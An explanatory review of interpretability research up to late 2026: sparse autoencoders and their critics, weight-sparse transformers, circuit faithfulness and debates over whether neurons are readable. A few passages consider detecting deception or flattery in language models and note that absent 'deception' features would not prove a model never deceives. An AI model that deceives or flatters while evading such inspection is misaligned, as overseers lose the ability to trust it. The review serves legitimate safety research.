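Templeton and colleagues found an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to mentions of it in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Other entries responded to security flaws in code, sycophantic praise and deception. When the researchers raised or lowered an entry's activation, the model's output changed to match the entry's label. This is better evidence than a list of the inputs that activate the entry most, because it shows that the entry's direction affects what the model does. But the researchers warn that a model can have an entry for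 lies without lying, just as people can know about lies without telling them.

The dictionaries were also incomplete. Fewer than 300 entries were active on a typical word fragment, and together they left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. About 2% of the entries in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million fragments. That left the largest dictionary with roughly 12 million working entries. Rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries, and nobody could say how large a dictionary would have to be to contain every concept, which matters to anyone who hopes to show that a model lacks some dangerous feature.

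Extraction is attractive to people who want networks to have readable parts, because it doesn't change the model and so doesn't reduce its performance. The risk is that the readable parts belong to the autoencoder rather than the model.

### Are the dictionaries real?

Several later findings made that risk look serious. Paulo and Belrose showed that two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random seeds can learn largely different directions. If those directions were the features that the model actually uses, changing the seed shouldn't change them this much.

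In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights could get interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. This can happen because even an untrained network passes on some information about which word it has just received, so some directions will respond to particular words. A direction labeled "responds to the word 'bridge'" scores well if the label is accurate, but the score doesn't show that the network learned anything or that it uses the direction in its calculations.

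Korznikov and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for the autoencoder itself. They fixed parts of it at random values and found that the resulting dictionaries could match fully trained ones on standard tests, including tests of how readable the entries are and how well they detect known concepts. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence that a trained dictionary has found the model's own features. The result doesn't show that every trained entry is meaningless, and changing an entry's activation can still show that a particular direction matters.

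Another problem is that an average over all entries can hide the ones that matter most. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured an entry's dominance, which is its share of the total activation on an input:

ρᵢ = fᵢ / Σⱼ fⱼ

They examined hundreds of autoencoders whose dictionaries had between 4,000 and 128,000 entries. In a typical one, the ten most frequently active entries supplied 7.8% of the activation on each input, and in some they supplied more than 30%. These entries tended to be harder to interpret and were more often near-copies of one another. A dictionary can therefore get a good average interpretability score from thousands of clear but rarely active entries, even if the few that supply much of the activation are hard to interpret.

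Zhang and Wang found that dictionaries with fewer active entries per input tended to have more dominant ones. A stronger sparsity penalty may therefore concentrate activity in a few broad entries instead of separating it into simpler parts.

They also explain how a rare entry's label can pass a test without being checked. For example, an entry might respond to both Socrates and Los Angeles but be active on only 0.01% of word fragments. A random sample of 1,000 fragments would have about a 90% chance of containing neither, in which case it would offer no evidence against the label "Socrates".

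In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether dictionary entries were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a single weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to labelled examples, did better than classifiers built from the entries, most clearly on requests unlike those in the training examples. The team decided to give research on these dictionaries a lower priority.

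The comparison is fair for that task, but the task favours the probe, because someone who knows what to look for and has labelled examples doesn't need a dictionary. A dictionary's main promise is to show what nobody thought to look for, such as an unexpected entry for deception, and a probe can't do that. The negative result still matters, because if a dictionary had cleanly separated the model's own concepts, an entry for harmful intent should have worked on unfamiliar requests too.

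### Does a network consist of features at all?

These problems might go away with better dictionaries. Two objections go further and question whether a complete dictionary could exist.

In 2024 Lewis Smith, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised what he called the strong feature hypothesis. The hypothesis is that everything a network computes consists of discrete features, represented as directions, and the connections between them, so a list of features and circuits would fully explain the network. Plenty of evidence, from Network Dissection onwards, supports the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions, but Smith argued that this evidence doesn't establish the strong hypothesis.

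The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an example of what could be missing. Someone might truthfully say that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although no line of its code contains that rule. The tendency comes from how the program's rules work together. A network could similarly tend to flatter or deceive without having any direction that represents flattery or deception.

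A dictionary of features can also miss the operations a network performs. Suppose a network stores the day of the week as a point on a circle and adds three days by rotating the point three sevenths of the way around. A dictionary could contain seven directions, each labeled with the correct day, but no entry for the rotation, so someone reading it would learn which day it was but not how the network computed it.

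One reply is that understanding a network has to start with dividing it into parts. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues argue that without independent parts, the number of states to understand grows exponentially. Ten on-or-off features can combine into 1,024 states but need only ten explanations. This is a good reason to look for features, but it can't show that they account for everything.

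A stronger reply is that an explanation can include more than a list of features. A programmer could explain the chess program's early queen moves by tracing how its rules interact, and a researcher could study the circle's rotation in the weights. Features would still be useful, but they would be only part of the explanation. This reply weakens one argument for safety, because failing to find a "deception" entry, even in a perfect dictionary, wouldn't prove that a model never deceives. The toy-model paper partly addressed this by proposing to check which circuits such features take part in, but a tendency like the chess program's may involve no such feature.

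The philosopher Eamon Duede (2023) raised a broader doubt, that representation in a deep network may be holistic. On this view, the trained network as a whole represents its subject, and its individual parts need not represent anything on their own. A unit's contribution would depend on what all the others were doing, so labelling units or directions one at a time would be a mistake. Hinton and colleagues made a milder version of this point in 1986, when they warned that understanding local units can be illusory.

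One reply to holism is that researchers have successfully studied some parts of networks on their own. Olah and colleagues rebuilt a family of curve detectors by hand, which would be very hard to explain if those neurons had no meaning apart from the rest of the network. Changing the Golden Gate Bridge entry also had the effect expected from its label. A holist could answer that these are favourable cases, and that the label describes how the part works inside one particular network.

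Other evidence favours the holist. The "factual" direction that Lampinen and colleagues found in Gemma 3 reversed its meaning for some questions as the conversation changed, so what it indicated depended on the rest of the model's state. Networks seem to contain both kinds of part, and how much of the computation each accounts for is an empirical question. Training may also affect the proportions, since Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks reached the same loss with either mostly clean neurons or mostly mixed ones.

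## From 2025 to 2026: language models trained with few connections

Jermyn and colleagues had made the neurons of toy networks cleaner without increasing the loss, but Anthropic's researchers gave up on doing the same for language models. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI returned to the idea with a different constraint. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models in which almost every weight is zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The paper later appeared at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

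### Why few connections should separate meanings

In the dog and snow example, a neuron in the next layer needs one nonzero weight to read "dog" from the local code and two to read it from the rotated code. If a random rotation had mixed a layer of 2,000 units, the neuron would need nearly 2,000 nonzero weights. The loss doesn't normally depend on how many weights are nonzero, so training doesn't favor the local code. But a neuron with only a few nonzero weights can't read a concept spread over many units or write to many units. Gao and colleagues expected this limit to make the network less likely to spread concepts out.

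They also made the networks wider. If the number of nonzero weights stays fixed, doubling the number of units halves the average number of connections per unit. The network then has more units to represent concepts, and each unit does less of the computation.

### Keeping most weights at zero

The models have much the same design as GPT-2 and learn to continue Python code. After every training step, the program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each table and sets the rest to zero. If a table contains 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and may keep two weights, it becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A zeroed weight still gets a gradient at the next step, so it can return if it moves further from zero than a surviving one. The program keeps all the weights at first and gradually lowers the number it keeps over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at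 the end.

The program also zeroes three quarters of the activations at many points in the network, and it is designed to leave each neuron at least four weights so that fewer neurons become permanently inactive. A separate dense table stores how likely each token (a word fragment or symbol) is to follow the previous one, so the sparse weights don't need to encode this.

### Finding the smallest circuit

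Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task. They divided the network into nodes, each of which is a neuron, one number inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one channel (a single number) of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

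Every node gets a switch. When the switch is on, the node works normally. When it is off, the node's activation stays fixed at its average over the training data, so it carries no information about the current input. The network's weights don't change while a second round of training adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + k × (number of nodes switched on)

A switch has no useful gradient because it is either on or off, so the researchers substitute the gradient of a smooth curve. They usually stop at the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

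### The circuit that closes a string

In Python, quoted text must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that it began with. To predict the closing mark, the model therefore needs information about the opening one, which may be many tokens earlier.

It does this with an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. The head calculates a query at the current position, and a key and a value at this position and every earlier one. It multiplies the query by each key, turns the products into shares that add up to 1, and averages the values using those shares. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the circuit in four steps:

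1. One channel of the residual stream marks an opening single quote, and another marks an opening double quote.
2. Two neurons in the first layer combine these channels. One is positive for either mark and so detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is always about the same positive number, so the head gives most of its share to the opening quote.
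4. The head copies the value from there to the last token. A positive value makes a closing double quote more likely, and a negative value makes a single quote more likely.

Suppose that query times key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at ten other tokens. The opening quote's share of the attention is e⁵/(e⁵ + 10) ≈ 0.94. If the value is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for the other tokens, the head outputs 0.94 when the opening quote is double and −0.94 when it is single.

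The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model can still do the task when every other node is fixed at its average value, but does much worse when only these 12 are fixed. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Only some of the nodes have a single meaning across all the training data.

A second circuit provides better evidence that the researchers understood the model, because they used it to predict mistakes. The model must close a list with one bracket, or a nested list with two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The average falls as the number of tokens grows, so a long nested list can score lower than a short flat one. Two open brackets among ten tokens give 0.2,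 but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten. As predicted, the complete model, with nothing removed, often failed to close long nested lists properly, and so did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also made the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and working through each by hand took about a day. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task.

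### The price of readability

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with the same loss on the training data. Three changes affected loss and circuit size differently:

| Change | Prediction | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | worse | smaller |
| Larger total, same number of nonzero weights | better | smaller |
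| More training data | better | generally larger |

The second row is encouraging because it means larger models can be both more capable and easier to read. But Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of the extra computation arises because current chips multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little time. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce the extra computation, but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still described the size limit and the extra computation as obstacles.

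This fits Elhage and colleagues' expectation that readable features would be hard to combine with competitive performance.

### Bridges to ordinary models

OpenAI sees two ways around the compute that sparse training requires. Researchers could find more efficient ways to train readable models, or they could use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. To do the latter, Gao and colleagues train the sparse model alongside a series of bridges. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations at one point into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back.

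Training penalises errors in the conversion. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's output and that of hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. Training covers only hybrids that cross once, because L crossing points give 2^L ways to mix the models.

The researchers tried this on a dense model with four layers. They gave it a double-quoted string, changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel to the value for a single quote, and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the other test, they changed a channel that distinguishes lines of code that should end in a colon from those that shouldn't. The dense model's output again moved in the expected direction, but less sharply.

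The researchers picked these two nodes by hand in one small model. As with the Golden Gate Bridge entry, the tests show that changing a direction changes the output, but not that the dense model works out the quote type through the same steps. Gao and colleagues also point out that a bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so it could have some of the same problems.

### Do the circuits belong to the model?

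In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main comparison on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, though on one of three tasks the advantage was small and not every sparse model had it. The circuits also looked readable, but Drori found that the search for a small circuit can produce one the model doesn't use.

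One test was a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after one about a girl. Training gave the model no reason to learn this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" required about ten nodes.

Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. In the examples used for the search, one person was always male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. Many runs found a circuit that used this shortcut. The shortcut fails when both people have the same gender, but the full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it can't have been relying on it. Some nodes also changed meaning, including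 one that was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit.

Drori blames the search, not sparse training. He also set switched-off nodes to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits but, he suspects, less faithful ones. His results still cast some doubt on the 16-fold figure, which depends on the same kind of search, and nobody has repeated the comparison with a stricter one. They cast less doubt on the bracket circuit, because it correctly predicted errors in the full model.

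### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether a short description could cover everything a weight does.

They set one weight to zero and record the passages where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes 100 short Python functions, each a guess about when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a function, they restore the weight only where the function is true and call the share of the damage this repairs the recovery. They then restore the weight only where the function is false and call the share repaired the inverse.

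score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

If restoring the weight where the function is true repairs 90% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repairs 20%, the score is 0.8. A weight passes if its score is 0.75 or above. The function must be true at no more than half of all positions, so a random guess can score only about 0.5.

| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on new text | Pass reliably over ten new samples |
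|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (ICML 2026) reports ranges that match the first column. The second column is more informative, because many passes in the dense models depended on which text the researchers sampled. Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. Code may simply be easier to describe than general text.

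Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the stricter test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of weights have an explanation if zeros are counted, but a zero weight explains nothing about what the model does. The test is also too strict in some ways. Its functions can use only nearby tokens, so they can't express "this phrase refers to a person". One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token and 0.83 when they could use tokens up to eight positions back.

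The method can also reveal details that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers. Some of its nine incoming weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit ones. But the descriptions give only the conditions under which a weight matters and don't explain what the model computes with it.

### Few active neurons instead of few weights

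Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, kept the weights dense and limited how many neurons could be active. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each layer of neurons computes

output = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

where TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero. In their main model, each layer has 8,192 neurons and only eight are active at a time.

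To measure readability, they had a language model describe a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then use the description to sort 20 new passages into active and inactive. Over 100 random neurons, the language model sorted 86.6% of passages correctly, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for those in a dense model with the same number of neurons. Guessing would give 50%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the limit on activity. Bricken and colleagues had found that neurons still had several meanings when only one could be active, so the limit may work better when it is less extreme and there are many neurons to choose from.

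The researchers trained 35 models to find out how much width makes up for sparsity. The loss approximately followed

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss by a factor of 8^0.015. To cancel this, M has to grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3. This sounds cheap, but it compares one sparse model with another. The dense model that matched the main model's loss had 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many. The network also has to calculate all 8,192 activations before it can find the largest eight, so it doesn't save that computation.

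Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits behind single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its usual probability. Of 15 further examples, 14 needed 50 or fewer neurons, and the median was 12. These circuits are harder to compare with Gao and colleagues' because each one explains a single sentence. Korznikov's team also set all the other neurons to zero, as Drori did. All 35 models started from the same seed, so the results don't show whether the same neurons would appear in another run.

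The model is most useful as a test for other methods, because researchers know which neurons produced each output. A sparse autoencoder's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.465 with those of the true neurons. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Neither recovered the neurons exactly, even when each had the right number of entries and the right number of them active.

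### Writing the weights directly

The most direct way to give a unit a stable meaning is to choose that meaning, as early connectionists did when they set connections by hand. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had language models set the connections instead. An AI agent writes the weights of a small transformer in code, sees how accurate the transformer is, and revises the weights, typically 30 to 50 times. The agent is not allowed to train the weights.

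The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 100% accuracy on new examples in all 13 algorithmic tasks, including sorting and multiplication. To find the greatest common divisor of A and B, it used a version of Euclid's method and repeatedly replaced the pair with

(|A − B|, min(A, B))

Starting from 12 and 18, this gives (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and finally (6, 0), after which the pair stops changing. The network needs only three ReLU units for each step and repeats the step 1,000 times.

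The agent did less well on language tasks. On three of the four, it did clearly better than always giving the most common answer, but not on the fourth, recognising paraphrases. The best model for judging whether a film review is positive has 1,515 handwritten word patterns and a rule that reverses praise after a word like "not".

To check readability, Mehta and colleagues had Opus describe each model in at most 200 words, then had another session that had never seen the model rebuild it from the description. All the rebuilt algorithmic models were 100% accurate, and the rebuilt language models lost about 1.4 points on average. Opus can solve the algorithmic tasks without a description, so accuracy alone proves little, and the size of the rebuilt models is better evidence. They were typically 1.7 times as large as the originals, while models built without the description were about 2,000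 times as large.

The method works best when somebody already knows how to do the task. That limits its value for understanding large language models, which do many things that nobody can write down as a procedure.

### Simple circuits and complicated goals

None of these circuits does anything that would worry a safety researcher. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised this in a comment on leogao's forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which announced OpenAI's work. He asked how the method would scale, since the circuitry for a model's goals and principles presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

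Gao and colleagues accept much of this. They expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, perhaps too large for people to read without automated help, and they think capable models might do some things in ways that have no simple description. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao adds that random neurons in the sparse models are generally much less readable than those in the selected circuits. A commenter on that piece argued that full understanding can't be achieved, because being certain about even one answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model.

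Gao replies that small readable models can teach researchers how to build larger readable ones. A fully readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, would help them make a readable GPT-2, and the forum post suggests that understanding a model at the level of GPT-3 could help build a general theory of cognition. This assumes that large dense models reuse mechanisms found in small sparse ones. Some evidence supports that assumption, such as the bracket mistakes that both kinds of model made, but it comes from small models and simple tasks.

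Small readable models can be useful to science without that assumption when the model is itself the scientific result and doesn't have to explain a larger network. Mehta and colleagues' agent also wrote a program that predicts activity in the visual cortex from 14 kinds of calculation, such as the curvature of contours. On brain scans from a separate study, the program beat all seven older readable models they compared it with. In work on people listening to stories, the researchers noticed a confound in the data partly because the agent's models were readable.

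For safety, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on text that involves deception, refusals or the pursuit of goals. This would take much less work than explaining a whole model and would address Kokotajlo's question more directly, but it would depend on bridges carrying over something much more complicated than the type of a quotation mark.

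## October and November 2026: the claim that ordinary networks are already readable

OpenAI built its sparse models on the assumption that ordinary training tangles concepts together. Nick Cammarata did as much as anyone to spread that view. He co-wrote *Zoom In* and later launched OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically. On 15 October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that the view was mostly mistaken.

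Cammarata's essay offers a working hypothesis that people can understand a network through its own neurons and connections, without first training a second model such as a sparse autoencoder. Under this hypothesis, neurons looked unreadable because early networks had flawed architectures, researchers had weak tools, and people described neurons by listing objects when the network had learned something more general.

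### Two readings of the cat and car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is the one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In 2020 Olah and colleagues took it for a mixture of unrelated things. Superposition was later proposed as the reason for the mixture, since a cat and a car rarely fill the same part of a picture. On this account, the pairing is an accident, cats might have been paired with pianos instead, and knowing what shares a neuron would tell a researcher almost nothing.

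Six years later, Cammarata looked again at the grid of images that activate this neuron and asked what one thing they might have in common. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the essay and the reactions to it, quotes a passage describing how he decided within seconds that it was a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

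"V shape" is better than a clever redescription because it predicts responses that "cat or car" doesn't. Cat legs fit the description less obviously. It would help to adapt the tests that Olah and colleagues ran on curve detectors, for example by showing the neuron plain drawings of Vs at different angles.

The 2020 case for mixing also drew on other neurons. Olah and colleagues had found a neuron that detected only cars, and in the next layer its signal went mostly to neurons that seemed to detect dogs. Cammarata's explanation is that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred pose neurons, each of which detects one pose in cars, dogs and other objects. A neuron for "facing left" would look like a mixture of dogs and cars to anyone who described it by naming objects. When Cammarata is stuck on a neuron, he tries to describe it without using groups of nouns.

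### Recursive generalisation

Some neurons do respond to things with nothing in common. Cammarata attributes most of these to recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy", which contains them, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but "iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated to someone who hasn't seen "diy".

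Superposition and recursive generalisation give opposite reasons for two things to share a neuron. In superposition, they share it because they rarely occur together and so rarely interfere. In recursive generalisation, they share it because treating them alike helps the network, which is the reason Hinton and colleagues gave in 1986 for letting chimpanzees and gorillas share units. The difference matters to researchers because a grouping is informative only if its members are related.

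Retraining could help separate the two explanations. If networks pack unrelated things together arbitrarily, a new seed should usually produce new pairings, but if the things that share a neuron are related, they should do so more often than chance in every run. Cammarata's observation that larger models have narrower neurons fits both explanations, since superposition should also lead to less sharing when there are more neurons.

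Looking for a hidden common theme is risky because a determined person may always find one. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues judged that random directions looked as meaningful as units, and the rotation experiment later showed how misleading such impressions can be. Some of Cammarata's themes are easy to check. One neuron in a frontier language model responded to "pr", encoded web addresses and Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr". He also found "pr" when he translated the Bengali. A theme such as "pointed" depends more on judgement.

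A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates the opposite danger. Someone who hadn't studied thermodynamics could look at a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system and see only a jumble of examples. A failure to find a theme is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The post's title also distinguishes superposition from neuron polysemanticity, which the October debate often failed to do. Qwen3-32B, one of the models Cammarata examined, has 25,600 neurons in each layer, and each adds its output to a residual stream of 5,120 numbers. At most 5,120 directions in that stream can be at right angles to one another, so the outputs of many neurons must overlap there even if every neuron has a clear meaning.

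### The repaired image network

Early researchers had the most trouble with the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the architecture, which he says made the later layers "overflow". He applied ordinary improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data. After that, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, and he found the model broadly readable throughout.

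This result is the essay's strongest evidence against superposition as an explanation for that layer. The repaired network had no more capacity than the original and was trained on the same images. If a shortage of neurons had forced the original to mix its features, the repaired network should have had to mix them too.

It also matters to anyone who wants readable networks, because the changes were meant to improve learning and made the networks more readable as a by-product. But not all "ordinary improvements" have this effect. Batch normalisation made AlexNet slightly more accurate but less readable, and softmax linear units made neurons look cleaner while probably hiding other features.

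Overflowing late layers can't explain what happens near the input. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers, where curve detectors had been the best examples of readable neurons. The autoencoders found curve detectors that people had missed when examining single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. This is some evidence that the neurons aren't a complete list of what the early layers represent, but it isn't conclusive, because an autoencoder can split a neuron into parts even if the network doesn't use them separately.

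### From 1.7% to 90%

Reports of the essay often compare two numbers that come from different models and different tests. OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of a language model's neurons in 2023, and Cammarata could interpret about 90% in 2026.

| Audit | What was counted | What counted as readable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | all 307,200 neurons | a written description accounts for over half the variation in activation | 1.7% |
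| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | a random 500 neurons | one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles | one main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |

In the 2023 project, GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what activated it. GPT-4 then used only that description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token of some text. The score measured how closely the estimates followed the real activations. Only about 5,200 neurons, or 1.7%, passed, meaning that their descriptions accounted for more than half the variation.

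A neuron can fail that test and still have one main meaning. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 tokens, a neuron's activation reaches 10 on one token, because of the concept it mainly detects, and 2 on 50 others for unrelated reasons. A perfect description of the concept then accounts for only about a third of the variation, because the weak, unrelated activations produce most of it.

The new GPT-2 XL audit is the most useful of the three because it used the same model as the 2023 project. The rise from 1.7% to about 70% can't come from better networks, so it must come from better tools, a more lenient standard, or both. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way. The choice of standard matters far more, and two people could disagree about whether a neuron with secondary responses still has "one main meaning".

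The audit of Qwen3-32B adds a different way of counting. Each neuron in a modern language model usually calculates

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the input from the residual stream, g and u are two lists of weights, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and reduces large negative ones almost to zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. If g · x is 3 and u · x is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u · x is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7. The neuron always writes the same direction to the residual stream, but a negative activation writes it with the opposite sign.

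A pole is one side of this range, either the positive activations or the negative ones. Separating them makes sense because they have opposite effects on the rest of the network, but it also makes the total look better. If one neuron's positive side detects legal text and its negative side detects recipes, an audit of poles counts two readable items where an audit of neurons might count one polysemantic neuron. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, both poles would pass in only 81% of neurons. This hardly matters in GPT-2, whose nonlinearity never goes much below zero.

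Besides the 90% with one main job, about 7% of Qwen3-32B's poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata didn't yet understand another 2–4%. He calls these audits preliminary. He also reports similar results for Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model with trillions of parameters, and finds dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly alike. That similarity counts slightly against superposition, because Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to offer less advantage in models that run only part of the network at a time.

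### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) released the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. They report that the neurons of language models are sparse, predictable, and easy to describe briefly.

The paper tests sparsity by removing activations according to their strength to find which ones the model needs. If a model can work with only the strong activations, a description that ignores the weak ones loses little. But some weak activations matter. When both g · x and u · x are negative, the activation is positive but small. For example, values of −3 and −2, respectively, give about 0.28. The paper describes restoring a model's reasoning by putting these "double-negative" activations back.

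Tigges and colleagues also traced the subcircuits around a neuron, meaning the neurons that drive it and the ones that use its output, instead of looking only at the texts that activate it. They grouped similar subcircuits into modes. Some neurons have one mode, some have mostly one, and others have several. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Another responds to the percent sign in phrases such as "the 1%" when the text is about inequality, and passes its signal to neurons for social class and shares of wealth. Olah and colleagues had established the meaning of curve detectors in a similar way, but AI agents now do most of the work.

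The paper tests descriptions of neurons with four tasks: identifying which texts activate a neuron (detection), identifying which of the neuron's modes a text belongs to (mode classification), predicting how strongly the neuron responds (simulation), and writing new text to activate it (input synthesis). The main result is that descriptions predict with 95% accuracy when neurons activate.

The significance of a 95% score depends heavily on what share of the test texts activate the neuron. If half do, guessing scores 50% and 95% is impressive. If only one in 20 does, a description that always predicts "inactive" also scores 95%. Input synthesis is harder to pass by accident, because someone with a wrong description is unlikely to write text that activates the neuron strongly.

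Tigges and colleagues also ran their analysis on random directions. This comparison addresses the worry raised by the 2013 work more directly than convincing examples could, because if the procedure found a neat meaning for every random direction, finding one for a neuron would not show that neurons are special.

### Evidence from outside Goodfire

Goodfire sells interpretability, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* puts its February 2026 valuation at $1.25 billion. Because Goodfire has a financial interest in the subject, work by other groups counts for more as evidence.

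Arora and colleagues had already questioned the belief that circuits made of neurons must be large. Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoders partly because the neurons' outputs were measured after the layer's weights had mixed them together. Arora's team measured the activations of the neurons themselves, where the nonlinearity privileges each axis, and used a better estimate of each neuron's contribution. The resulting circuits were as small as those built from sparse autoencoder entries and reproduced the model's behaviour just as well. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice.

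They also examined questions that require two steps, such as finding the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons carried out steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer. This is evidence that neurons are a practical basis for tracing circuits. It doesn't establish that each neuron is readable, because a circuit can be small even if nobody can say what any of its neurons represents.

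*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, 2026), a study at Anthropic, looked at what neurons do to the output instead of what activates them. It describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely, both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention John. Someone who looked only at the inputs would probably call the neuron polysemantic, although its effect is the same each time.

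In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. The measure is narrow. If the "John" neuron counts as having one meaning, that meaning is a word rather than a person, and an auditor could not tell from it which John the model was representing.

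In contrast to these results, Colin and colleagues found that people recognised patterns better from dictionary directions in a vision model than from its neurons. They showed 481 participants the images that most strongly activated a neuron or a dictionary direction, then asked them to recognise the same pattern in new images. The researchers compared only directions that demonstrably contribute to the model's decisions, so the dictionaries' advantage isn't just a result of picking directions that are easy to recognise but unused by the model.

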